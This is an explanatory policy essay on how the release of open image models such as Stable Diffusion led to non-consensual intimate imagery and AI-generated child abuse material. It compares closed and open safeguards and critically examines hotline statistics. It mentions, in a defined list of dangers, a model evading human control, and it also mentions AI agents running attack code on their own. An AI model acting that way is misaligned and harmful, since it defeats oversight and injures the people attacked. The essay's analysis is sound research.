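# Why generative media became the clearest test case of harm from open AI releases

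## Background: open image models and the claim that they are a test case

Open-weight media models are AI systems that generate images, video or speech and can be downloaded, run and changed by anyone. The best-known early example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. Within weeks, people were using it to make fake sexual images of real people, and models built from it were later used to make sexual images of children. Some writers on AI policy have since treated the episode as a test case for open releases in general, including the large language models behind chatbots.

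Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also counts threats to make or share such images as part of the abuse, and avoids the phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" falsely implies consent. The term "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM) has replaced "child pornography" for the same reason. CSAM includes AI-generated images where the law covers them, and a fake sexual image of a real child is both NCII and CSAM. Most victims of NCII are women and girls. According to a press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, specialise in undressing women.

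The abuse is older than Stable Diffusion. People made fake nudes by hand in Photoshop, and Ding and colleagues recount that in December 2017 Reddit users made dozens of fake nudes of women celebrities with an early face-swapping model.

### How an image model works

A trained AI model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights, which determine what the model produces from a given input. The developer's computers set these numbers during training by adjusting them over a great many examples. Training takes far more computing power than running the finished model. Training Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of processor time on data-centre chips, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group behind the model's design. Running it needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good home computer has.

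A base model is a general model that a developer releases and others adapt, usually by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on a small set of new examples, such as paintings in one style or photographs of one person. The result is called a derivative model. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, because the base model can already generate images.

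Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image diffusion model. During training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise so that subtracting the prediction restores the picture. To make a new image, the software starts with pure noise, and the model removes it step by step, guided by the user's text. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, one-eighth the width and height, which keeps the computing needs low. How well such a model draws a subject depends heavily on what its training pictures showed.

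*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines an open model as one whose weights are widely available, even when the developer keeps the training data secret and the licence restricts some uses. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service.

### Two releases in 2022

OpenAI announced its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and kept the weights private. Users typed a request into a website, and the model ran on OpenAI's machines.

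The safeguards began with the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company's researchers built classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, to find sexual and violent pictures among hundreds of millions of captioned images. They started with a few hundred examples per category and had people label the difficult cases. They then set the classifiers to miss as little as possible, which meant discarding roughly 5 percent of the dataset, most of it harmless. They accepted this loss because a developer can always teach a model something later, but making it forget is much harder. They also trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material when asked for it, but still produced some.

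OpenAI built a second layer of safeguards into the service. It blocked requests that its text filters caught and used both software and staff to watch for misuse, according to its product page, *DALL·E 2*. It also rejected uploaded photos with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 new users a week. Users had by then made over 3 million images, and OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of those downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flags as violations and closed the accounts. Even if users had shared every image, that would be at most about 1,500 flags and 450 confirmed violations. These figures exclude whatever the system missed, so they don't measure total misuse. OpenAI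 could count violations only because every image was generated on its own servers.

The safeguards seem to have held fairly well against this particular abuse. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers who wrote about the two releases later in 2022, knew of no clear case in which someone had got particularly offensive content out of DALL·E 2. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, note that other researchers did later extract some sexual content, but they found no evidence that anyone had used the model to make NCII of particular people at scale. (Stephen Casper is an author of both works, so they are not independent judgments.)

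The start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. A week later, the programmer Willison (2022) described it as similar to DALL·E, with the crucial difference that "they released the whole thing." Stability AI had planned to give the weights only to people who registered and explained their purpose, but Casper and colleagues recount that someone leaked them a few days before the release.

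One of the two protections that came with the weights was a filter. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a safety classifier, on by default, that would remove images "that may not be desired by the model user", and adds that its settings "can be readily adjusted". The filter was meant to protect users from images they didn't want. Someone who wanted an abusive picture could turn it off, and because it was separate from the weights, the model worked as well without it.

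The other protection was the licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). It forbids users to exploit minors, harass or defame anyone, or break the law with the model, and it requires anyone who passes on a modified version to pass on the same restrictions. It does not explicitly mention sexual images of adults. The model card's list of misuses, which CompVis borrowed from another model's card, does include sexual content, but as content shown "without consent of the people who might see it", which concerns the viewer's consent. The closest it comes to protecting the person in the picture is an entry on impersonating people without their consent. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but it is hard to see how anyone could have exercised that right over a copy on a stranger's hard disk.

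The developers had also done little about the training data. CompVis acknowledged that the dataset contained adult material and was not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms. Kamachee and colleagues report that researchers later found CSAM in it as well.

The two releases are a poor test of the effect of openness because they differ both in who held the weights and in what the model had learned. An open model trained on filtered data would help to separate these causes, and later versions of Stable Diffusion come closer to that. Kamachee and colleagues blame the combination of pornographic training data, open weights and weak safeguards. Keeping a model closed does not by itself prevent harm. Ding and colleagues report that in December 2025, users of the social network X made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, a closed system. But OpenAI's remark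 about teaching and forgetting suggests that filtering gives less protection once the weights are released, since anyone who has them can train the model on the material that was filtered out.

### What sets open models apart

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones:

1. Broader access. Almost anyone can obtain the weights. A developer may set conditions on who gets them, but these are hard to enforce, as Meta found with its LLaMA language model in March 2023. Lack of expertise or computing power can still keep people out.
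2. Greater customizability. Users can fine-tune the model, shrink it or otherwise alter it, and can train away the behaviour that its developer built in. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, with similar problems, but on terms that they control.
3. Local use. People can run and adapt the model on their own hardware without sending data to anyone.
4. No recall. The developer and the hosting sites can stop new downloads. They cannot take back existing copies, which users can go on passing to each other.
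5. No monitoring. The developer does not see what people do with the model. A company that hosts the model for others could watch for misuse, but nobody is in that position when the model runs on a home computer.

The same five properties also give open models their benefits. Local use lets a hospital keep patient data in-house, and access to the weights lets outside researchers study a model even if its developer alters or retires it. Stability AI (2023) made a similar argument to the US House of Representatives, stressing that developers can freely adapt an open model for new applications. But together, these properties also let someone who wants to make NCII adapt the model to a chosen victim, at home and unobserved, and the developer can do nothing about it afterwards.

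### The claim and its premises

Casper and colleagues made the test-case claim within months of the release. They argued that even readers who don't much care about fake images should worry about the speed of events, because less than five months separated a carefully guarded model from a freely available one of similar ability, and the same could happen with more dangerous systems. Kamachee and colleagues make a more modest claim, that the image models of 2022 are a precedent for open video models. That is a short step, since the abuse is of the same kind and people share the models through many of the same sites. The step to language models is much longer and rests on five premises.

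1. The harm came at once. Reddit closed several forums for AI-generated pornography within days of the release, under its rule against non-consensual intimate media. For why so little stood between the release and the harm, see *Harm contained in the output and harm through information*.
2. The harm was visible. Outsiders could find the images, the tools and the communities online and could count them, at least roughly. See *What was counted, and why text-model misuse was not* and, on why being visible did not bring quick help, *Many separate victims and a slow response*.
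3. The harm needed little skill. This was less true of the bare model than people tend to remember. Kamachee and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion was not especially accessible by itself, and that the first abuse was mostly of celebrities. Private individuals became easy targets once other people had built add-on tools, including one from September 2022 that could teach the model a new face from three to five photographs. See *Personalization: how a general model came to target one person* and *Model hubs and the harm done by derivative models*.
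4. Open release contributed to the harm. Some of it would have happened anyway. Casper and colleagues concede that AI generators for offensive content were probably inevitable; their complaint is that these arrived too soon for law and safety work to keep up. See *Marginal risk: what open image models added to older tools and closed services*, *Voice cloning: a weaker case against open release* and *Irreversibility: what could not be recalled and what earlier choices changed*.
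5. The experience therefore informs decisions about other open models. The other four premises could all hold and this one still fail, if language models do their damage by a different route. See *How supporters and critics of open weights use the record*, *Lessons that carry over to open-weight language models* and *Where the precedent fails for open-weight language models*.

### What people feared from open language models

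From 2022 to 2024 the argument about open language models was mostly about other dangers: that a model would give non-experts the information to build biological or chemical weapons, help attackers break into computer systems, or turn out disinformation in bulk. The first two appear in the official US definition of a "dual-use" model, which NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) quotes, along with a third danger, that a model might evade human control. (NTIA is the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department.)

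Evidence on these dangers was thin. Kapoor and colleagues, who include staff of Meta and Hugging Face, surveyed seven kinds of misuse. For most of them, they found that past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what closed models and older technology such as web search already make possible. NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was not enough to determine whether restrictions on open weights were warranted, or to rule out restrictions in the future. The agency also noted that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after someone had developed or released one with the dangerous ability. Image models with such abilities had already been released, which largely explains why people in the language-model debate cited them as an example.

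The evidence on language models has changed since 2022. In 2025 several companies put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological misuse, according to a summary of the 2026 international safety report in Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*. This does not mean the tests observed such help, but few people in 2022 would have expected that result. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open models less than a year behind the leading closed models in November 2025. The 2026 edition adds that misuse is harder to prevent and to trace when the weights are open, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

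## Harm contained in the output and harm through information

Much of the comparison between image models and language models depends on how much a user still has to do to cause harm once the model has responded. Someone who has made a fake nude of a real person has very little left to do, but someone who has asked a chatbot how to make a nerve agent still has nearly all the work ahead.

Harm contained in the output is complete, or nearly so, once the model has produced the image, audio or text, because making the item is already a wrong or a crime, or the only step left is to send it to somebody. Harm through information uplift occurs only if a person successfully acts on information from the model. Uplift is the amount by which a model's help raises someone's chance of success. That person still has to get materials, build something, test it and use it, and may fail at any point. A rough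 way to sort cases is to ask whether the user would already have wronged someone if they stopped as soon as the model finished.

### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe the steps from a model to a harm as a "misuse chain". A person first needs the AI model and whatever other capabilities the act requires. The person then carries out the misuse, which causes harm, for instance when other people see the content. Afterwards society can respond, such as by punishing the person responsible. Anderljung and Hazell drew up the chain to show where someone could intervene, but it also helps show how much the model contributes to a harm.

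Two of their case studies fall near opposite ends of this range. In the first, from 2021, two researchers took a drug-design program that normally steered away from toxic molecules and made it steer towards them. Running on an old laptop, it listed over 40,000 toxins within a few hours, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The list itself harmed nobody. To use it, someone would have needed the ingredients and a way to make and spread the substance. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think that controls outside AI, such as chemical-synthesis companies screening their orders, probably matter more here than controls on the model.

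Their case study on images covers two kinds of fake made with the same software, pornographic fakes of real people and fakes meant to mislead the public. For both, they suggest invisible watermarks that would let social media platforms detect generated pictures and label or remove them. A label may well stop people from believing a false news picture, but it does much less for the victim of a fake nude, because that harm does not depend on anyone believing the image is real.

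The length of the chain also affects what anyone can do about a misuse. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures late in the chain, since these can respond to what someone did and so hinder fewer legitimate users. They favour restricting the capability itself when later measures are not enough, the harm is large and a well-targeted restriction exists. With a fake nude, the late measures are taking the image down and punishing whoever made it, and by then the victim may already have suffered. With a toxin, the attempt can be stopped at several points before anyone gets hurt.

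### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack takes five steps: getting the information, acquiring materials, building the device, testing it and carrying out the attack. Suppose also that a would-be attacker has a 0.3 chance of managing each step, and that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one tells you nothing about success at another. The chance of managing all five is

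0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24%.

Now a model explains everything so well that the chance at the information step rises to 0.9:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0073, or 0.73%.

The five-step attack is now three times as likely to succeed, but more than 99 percent of attempts still fail. If the act has only one step, the same improvement raises the success rate from 30 percent to 90 percent. In a thousand attempts, that is about five extra successes for the five-step attack and 600 for the one-step act. Saying that a model "triples the risk" therefore means little without the starting risk.

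The steps are probably not independent, because people who can handle dangerous materials also tend to be better than average at finding and following technical instructions. In the extreme case, 30 percent of would-be attackers can manage every step and the other 70 percent can manage none. The average success rate at each step is still 0.3, but now 30 percent of attempts succeed, and better information makes no difference because everyone it helps fails at the next step. But if a skilled team lacks only the information and has a 0.9 chance at each of the other four steps, raising its chance at the information step from 0.3 to 0.9 increases its overall chance from 20 percent to 59 percent. A model could therefore help a few capable people a lot while doing almost nothing for the typical novice.

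A model may also help with more than one step, for example by working out why a test failed. If it raised the chance of success at each step from 0.3 to 0.6, overall success would go from 0.24% to 7.8%, a 32-fold increase. Even without a model, three independent tries at each step would bring the overall chance to about 12%, although each try takes time and money and risks attracting attention.

So the calculation supports only the claim that better information adds little in absolute terms when several hard steps remain and the model doesn't help with them. Kapoor and colleagues raised the same possibility for biological weapons in 2024, noting that access to information might not be a major barrier and that stronger interventions might be available at later steps. The section *What was counted, and why text-model misuse was not* covers whether trials with real people bear this out.

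### Why making the image can be enough

Lawmakers have not generally waited for a picture to be shown to others before treating it as harmful, though one might say that a fake picture does no harm until then. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the US Supreme Court decided that a state may punish people for possessing sexual images of real children, even in their own homes. A later appeals court opinion, reproduced in full in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), gives the reasons: such an image is a permanent record of the child's abuse, and people who want such images create a market for producing more. Both reasons concern what happened in front of a camera, so they don't fit generated images well.

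The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM are all illegal. It is now also an offence to create an intimate fake of an adult without their consent, or to ask for one, according to a law firm's briefing, Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*. The maker does not have to share the image to commit the offence. Parliament passed that law in 2025, but the government brought it into force only after the Grok episode.

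The image can also hurt its victim without going any further, if the victim finds out that it exists. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reviews the evidence, in which victims report humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image, even when the material is entirely synthetic. In a survey by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit that employs Portnoff, 84 percent of teenagers and young adults recognised that deepfake nudes harm the people in them. That figure measures opinion, and there is still little direct research on victims. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether AI-generated CSAM produces its own pattern of trauma. They are more confident that the known effects of circulating abuse images, such as post-traumatic stress and self-blame, will follow when offenders use AI to multiply or alter those images.

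A fabricated sexual image can do harm without being published, because a blackmailer may send it only to the person it shows. Among reports of financial sexual extortion of children in which analysts could identify the tactics, 11 percent involved threats with fabricated sexual images of the child.

An injury is harder to identify if the victim never finds out. But the maker has still used the victim's likeness in a way the victim would almost certainly have refused, and has exposed the victim to the risk that the image gets out. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that the fakes teenagers make of their classmates sometimes spread well beyond the school.

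Some of the people depicted have already survived abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove CSAM online, found a web page linking to models adapted to reproduce 128 named victims, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. Police and platforms can recognise a known abuse image by its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, but a newly generated picture of the same child has no hash on file. Anyone with such a model can make new abuse images of a victim years after the abuse ended, and the victim can do very little to stop them.

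### The dispute over wholly synthetic images

All these arguments assume the image shows an identifiable person. It is much less obvious who suffers when a model generates a sexual image of a child who does not exist.

According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, the philosophers Moen and Sterri argued in 2018 that virtual child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may not be inherently harmful where no real child is involved. They also suggested that it might prevent some abuse by giving people with a sexual interest in children another outlet. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court had already struck down a ban on virtual CSAM on free speech grounds, because the ban covered material that was neither legally obscene nor made by abusing a child.

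That decision still governs generated images in the United States. Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, of using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children and of sending some to a minor. They conceded that the images showed no actual child. In August 2026, three judges on the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) that the government could not punish him for possessing the images at home, even if they were obscene. The judges had misgivings but considered themselves bound by precedent. Their decision concerned only possession at home, and he still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. Another appeals court, in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images of children, real or fictional.

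Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that synthetic images are less detached from real children than they look. Besides the CSAM in Stable Diffusion's training data, they point to offenders who fine-tune models on abuse images. In the LAW.co text of the Anderegg opinion, two judges add that demand for generated images might create demand for real ones to train models on, which would revive the market argument from *Osborne*. This is a serious concern about new models, but it applies less to one more image from an existing model, which needs no new training material. A model also doesn't need abuse images in its training data. Ó Ciardha and colleagues themselves warn that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two.

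A better argument, at least for realistic images, is that they make police work harder. Investigators who find an image need to know whether a child is in danger, and every convincing fake takes time they could spend on a real child. Offenders can also alter genuine abuse images to hide the child's identity or location. The Supreme Court rejected a version of this argument in 2002, reasoning that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. But generated images were far less convincing then, and the two concurring judges in Anderegg asked the Supreme Court for new guidance partly for this reason.

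The evidence is weakest on whether looking at synthetic images makes people more likely to abuse children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of CSAM users on the dark web in which those who viewed more, or more extreme, material were more likely to seek contact with children. That could be because the viewing changed them, or because the most dangerous people view the most. Some comparisons of whole populations found fewer sexual offences where pornography became easier to get, but they have similar problems. The Seventh Circuit's judges reviewed some of the research and found it inconclusive. All of these studies predate the spread of AI-generated images.

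The evidence for the "outlet" theory is no better. Proponents compare it to giving drug users a regulated supply. But Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that regulated drugs come in measured doses under supervision, while someone with an image model can privately make unlimited pictures, as extreme as they like. They do leave open the possibility that some carefully controlled material could help certain people avoid offending, if it neither depicts real children nor is built from images of them.

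Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove what. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think that anyone who calls this material harmless needs extraordinary evidence. American courts ask the government for strong evidence that the material leads to abuse. Neither side is likely to meet the standard set for it with the existing research.

Wholly synthetic CSAM is therefore a less clear example of harm contained in the output than a fake of a real person. Apart from any harm tied to the model's training data, most of the listed harms occur later, through other people's actions, such as when an offender uses the image to groom a child or a detective spends a week looking for a child who doesn't exist.

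### Hard cases

Some text is harmful in itself, and some images do harm only through the information they contain. A written threat, for example, harms its target as soon as they read it. Language models can write threats, but people can easily write them without a model, which is probably why threats are not among the seven kinds of misuse that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed. A technical drawing of a weapon does no harm until someone uses it to build the weapon.

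A cloned voice in a fraud call falls somewhere in between. The recording may be perfect, but the fraudster still has to reach the right person, keep up the pretence and get the money out, and the target may hang up or the bank may block the transfer. If someone used the same cloned voice for a fake sexual recording, the harm would be much like that of a fake nude. (*Voice cloning: a weaker case against open release* takes up the evidence on fraud.)

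Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or other sensitive information, work much like fraud calls. Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2018 experiment with software that wrote phishing tweets tailored to each target. It sent them far faster than a person could, and people clicked on the links about as often as they did on those in tweets written by a person. So a model can do most of the attacker's work, but the victim still has to fall for the message. Phishing is also hard to recognise from the output, because a good phishing email looks like an ordinary one from a colleague or a company, whereas a sexual image of a named person at least raises an obvious question about consent.

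A political fake works only if people see it and believe it. Anderljung and Hazell point out that influence campaigns on social media depend on accounts that look authentic, which a model's output does not supply. If the fake also degrades the politician it shows, that harm exists as soon as the fake is made.

A synthesis protocol, meaning instructions for making a chemical or biological agent, is the plainest case of information uplift, because the reader must still carry out every practical step. Whether possession is a crime is not enough to sort these cases. Since 2015, British law has made it an offence to possess any item containing advice on sexually abusing children, and according to the factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the new Act extends this to guides to making AI-generated CSAM. Such a manual causes harm through what readers do with it, but Parliament banned possession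 as a precaution.

The hardest case to classify is working attack code, a program that exploits a weakness in someone else's computer system. If a model only writes the code, a person still has to find a vulnerable target, adapt the program, run it and do something with the access, so this looks like harm through information. But an AI agent, a model connected to software tools so that it can run commands, read the results and try again, may be able to do all of this itself. The person chooses a target and starts the agent, which is similar to choosing a victim and starting an image generator. One remaining difference is that the attack depends on a weakness the system's owner can repair, while people whose photographs are online have nothing comparable to repair.

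In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models to automate even the search for weaknesses. *Lessons that carry over to open-weight language models* covers what has happened since. As agents take over more of the steps, an act that once needed a skilled person can become much like the fake nude, where the harm is contained in the output, even though the model is still producing text.

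### Speed, skill, visibility and severity

Image models took over the part of making fake nudes that used to require skill, and no difficult step remained. This largely explains why the abuse followed so soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, and why people with no training could join in once others had built tools for copying a face. Outsiders noticed partly because the harmful image is itself the evidence, and people who share it leave it where others can find it, although images kept on a home computer are as hard to count as private conversations with a chatbot. By contrast, someone who gets dangerous advice from a model, tries to use it and fails may never come to anyone's attention.

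Either kind of harm could be worse. In the illustrative calculation, better information would add equal harm in both cases if a successful five-step attack did only about 123 times as much damage as a successful one-step act. A biological attack that started an epidemic could do far more damage than that, even if nearly everyone who tried it failed.

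## What was counted, and why text-model misuse was not

Most of the figures on AI-generated abuse come from two child-protection hotlines that are older than any image generator: the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. The evidence on fake nudes of adults is thinner and consists mostly of website traffic and forum posts.

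Both hotlines began tracking AI material in early 2023, several months after the release of Stable Diffusion. They have no earlier figures, so a rise since 2023 does not show how much of the abuse the release caused.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The IWF's first large count, in 2023, covered one month on a single dark-web forum devoted to child sexual abuse. IWF staff found 20,254 AI-generated images there and set aside 11,108 as possibly criminal, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*. Twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours assessing those, or about 28 seconds an image. They confirmed that 2,978 broke British law, and 2,562 of these were so realistic that the law would treat them like real abuse images, according to IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true*.

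Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that 27 percent of more than 20,000 images were illegal, but that figure is a share of the 11,108 images that analysts assessed. Analysts confirmed that about 15 percent of all the images the IWF found on the forum were illegal. We can't infer much about the rest of the internet from either percentage, because people went to this forum specifically for abuse images.

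The IWF's yearly figures exclude the forum study and cover what analysts acted on in their ordinary work. They count both reports and individual items. A "report" is one web address, which may lead to a single picture or to hundreds. According to the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, analysts acted on 51 reports of AI-generated material in 2023 and 245 in 2024, an increase widely quoted as 380 percent. The 245 reports contained 7,644 images and a few videos, or about 31 items per report. Of these items, 7,063 were realistic, and the rest were things like cartoons.

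IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse for 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts the number of still images for that year at 4,586. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 still images for the first half of 2026.

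| Period | Still images | Videos | Total | Still images per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,050 | 13 | 7,063 | about 590 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 8,029 | about 380 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not included | | about 1,050 |

The "record high" of 2025 depends on counting videos and still images together. The number of still images fell by about 35 percent that year, while the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. A video isn't equivalent to an image, so the 14 percent rise in the combined total doesn't mean much. The rise in video is probably real, because realistic AI video of this kind had only just appeared in 2024. But the increase of more than 26,000 percent that the IWF and Kamachee and colleagues quote mostly reflects the small starting number.

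The 40 percent in Pandey's headline, by contrast, understates the increase, because it compares six months with twelve. The IWF found almost three times as many still images per month in early 2026 as in 2025. Pandey's article also uses a slightly lower total for 2025, 4,512, which makes little difference. IWF (2026) also compares the half-year with the whole of 2025, announcing that it had passed that year's total.

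It isn't clear why still images fell in 2025. Some offenders may have switched to video, and analysts may have missed more of the fakes. In 2024 they recorded an image as AI-generated only if its source or its metadata, the information stored with the file, suggested it. A glossy, airbrushed look also used to help them spot fakes, but by 2025 many fakes were as grainy and badly lit as real photographs. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that analysts often spot a fake only because they already know the child in it.

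The undercount of AI images gets worse as the technology improves, because analysts record a perfect fake as a photograph of real abuse. AI images made up about 1 percent of the 449,298 criminal images that the IWF recorded in 2025, and the true share is probably higher.

The counts also depend on how much the public reports and how hard analysts search. According to IWF's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases*, 78 percent of the reports in one set of AI cases came from the public and the rest from analysts' searches. The total can therefore rise because more people have heard of the hotline, or because an analyst finds one site with a thousand pictures. Image counts also can't be converted into victim counts, since some offenders make large sets showing the same child.

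The IWF's figures are still good evidence that at least this much material existed, because trained people looked at each item and applied a legal definition. They are much weaker evidence of how fast the amount is growing.

### The American figures

By law, US technology companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports had nothing to do with images made by AI, so the more than 300-fold increase over two years does not measure growth in fake images.

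The reporting form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who interviewed companies and NCMEC about it, found that companies tick it for different reasons. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* lists some of them: a new AI-generated image, a typed request for one, an attempt to upload an old abuse image to an AI service, and an old abuse image found in data a company was collecting to train a model.

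In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. A press release for a Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. Bloomberg's reporters did not establish until January 2026 that Amazon's reports came from scans of training data and that none concerned an AI-generated image. NCMEC had not known where the material came from, and the director of its CyberTipline complained in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that Amazon had provided almost no information about its origin.

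Pfefferkorn's letter, itself a correction, at first described Amazon's finds as known abuse images of real victims. She soon added that many were probably not CSAM at all, because Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag even loose matches. Amazon has since published a human review of 1,098,047 such reports from all of 2025. Its staff confirmed 4,376 (0.4 percent), and the company withdrew the rest.

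NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks the 2025 total down as follows. Apart from Amazon's, each number is a minimum.

| What the report was about | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or manipulating abuse files with AI tools, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| An AI connection, but too little information to say what it was | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded image and a text prompt | 30,000 |
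| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as chat-based grooming | 3,000 |

Only the 7,000 reports, less than half a percent of the total, clearly describe somebody who made or had an AI-generated abuse image. The 30,000 are attempts, some of which presumably failed. The 145,000 certainly involve abuse files, but they are harder to interpret because NCMEC's two descriptions of the category differ slightly and neither indicates how often the tool produced a new image.

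The table also doesn't add up. Without Amazon, the categories come to about 330,000 reports, but subtracting Amazon from the total leaves about 400,000. Rounding probably does not explain a gap of about 70,000. Childlight, a child safety institute, arrived at more than 400,000 from NCMEC's data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

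Taking Amazon out of the later total still leaves a sixfold rise, from 67,000 to 400,000. By Pfefferkorn's account, Amazon AI Services also filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if it ticked the AI box on all of them, reports from everyone else rose about elevenfold. But companies also became better at detecting such behaviour and more used to reporting it, and the totals don't separate that from a change in what users did. Pfefferkorn took the Amazon correction as good news because it suggested that few reports were about AI-generated images. NCMEC's later breakdown fits that view if one looks at the 7,000, but fits it much less well if the 145,000 mostly describe people making new abuse images out of old ones.

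Companies also make the opposite mistake and fail to label AI-generated files. Between January 2023 and December 2025, they marked just over 11,000 images and videos in their reports as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. The staff count is a better measure of the volume of AI-generated material than the number of reports with an AI label, which is far too high, or the number of files that companies label, which is far too low. But it includes only the files that staff recognised as AI-generated.

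In 2024 and 2025, NCMEC knew of more than 275 identified children who were direct victims of AI-generated CSAM. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. This count is the smallest of the CyberTipline figures and the hardest to dispute, but it is a minimum because most victims of pictures that circulate anonymously will never be identified.

### Surveys, helplines and web traffic

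Hotlines learn only of images that someone reports. Surveys can also cover unreported images, but most existing ones don't measure the number of victims.

In a 2024 survey by Thorn, which Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, one in ten minors said they knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. That figure measures how many minors knew of such incidents, not how many had made the images or been depicted in them. If one boy in a school of a thousand makes a fake nude and a hundred pupils hear about it, the result for that school is also one in ten. The survey does suggest that such incidents are no longer rare. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also cite a survey in which 56 percent of law enforcement professionals had come across cases of "nudify" tools used on minors, but that figure doesn't show how many cases each of them had seen.

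Victims' own reports are a closer measure of harm. British children can use Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, to get sexual images of themselves taken down or blocked. Since 2025 they have been able to say that they believe an image is fake. According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 397 reports in 2025 included at least one image the child believed was fake, as did 420 in the first six months of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the imagery met the legal definition of CSAM in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports.

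The children are well placed to know that they never posed for a picture, but they usually can't know how someone made it, and the category includes ordinary photo editing. Children using the service may also have been more aware of the option in early 2026 than in early 2025. The number of victims must be higher than these figures, because a child is counted only if they know about the image, know about the service and are willing to contact it.

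For sites that sell fake nudes, the usual source is Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. Kamachee and colleagues report its finding that 34 providers had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, and that spam links to such services had increased by more than 2,000 percent since the start of that year. Graphika also found 52 groups on the messaging app Telegram with at least a million users in all. (Kamachee and colleagues date the Telegram figure to September 2024 but cite a report from 2023, so the year is presumably a slip.)

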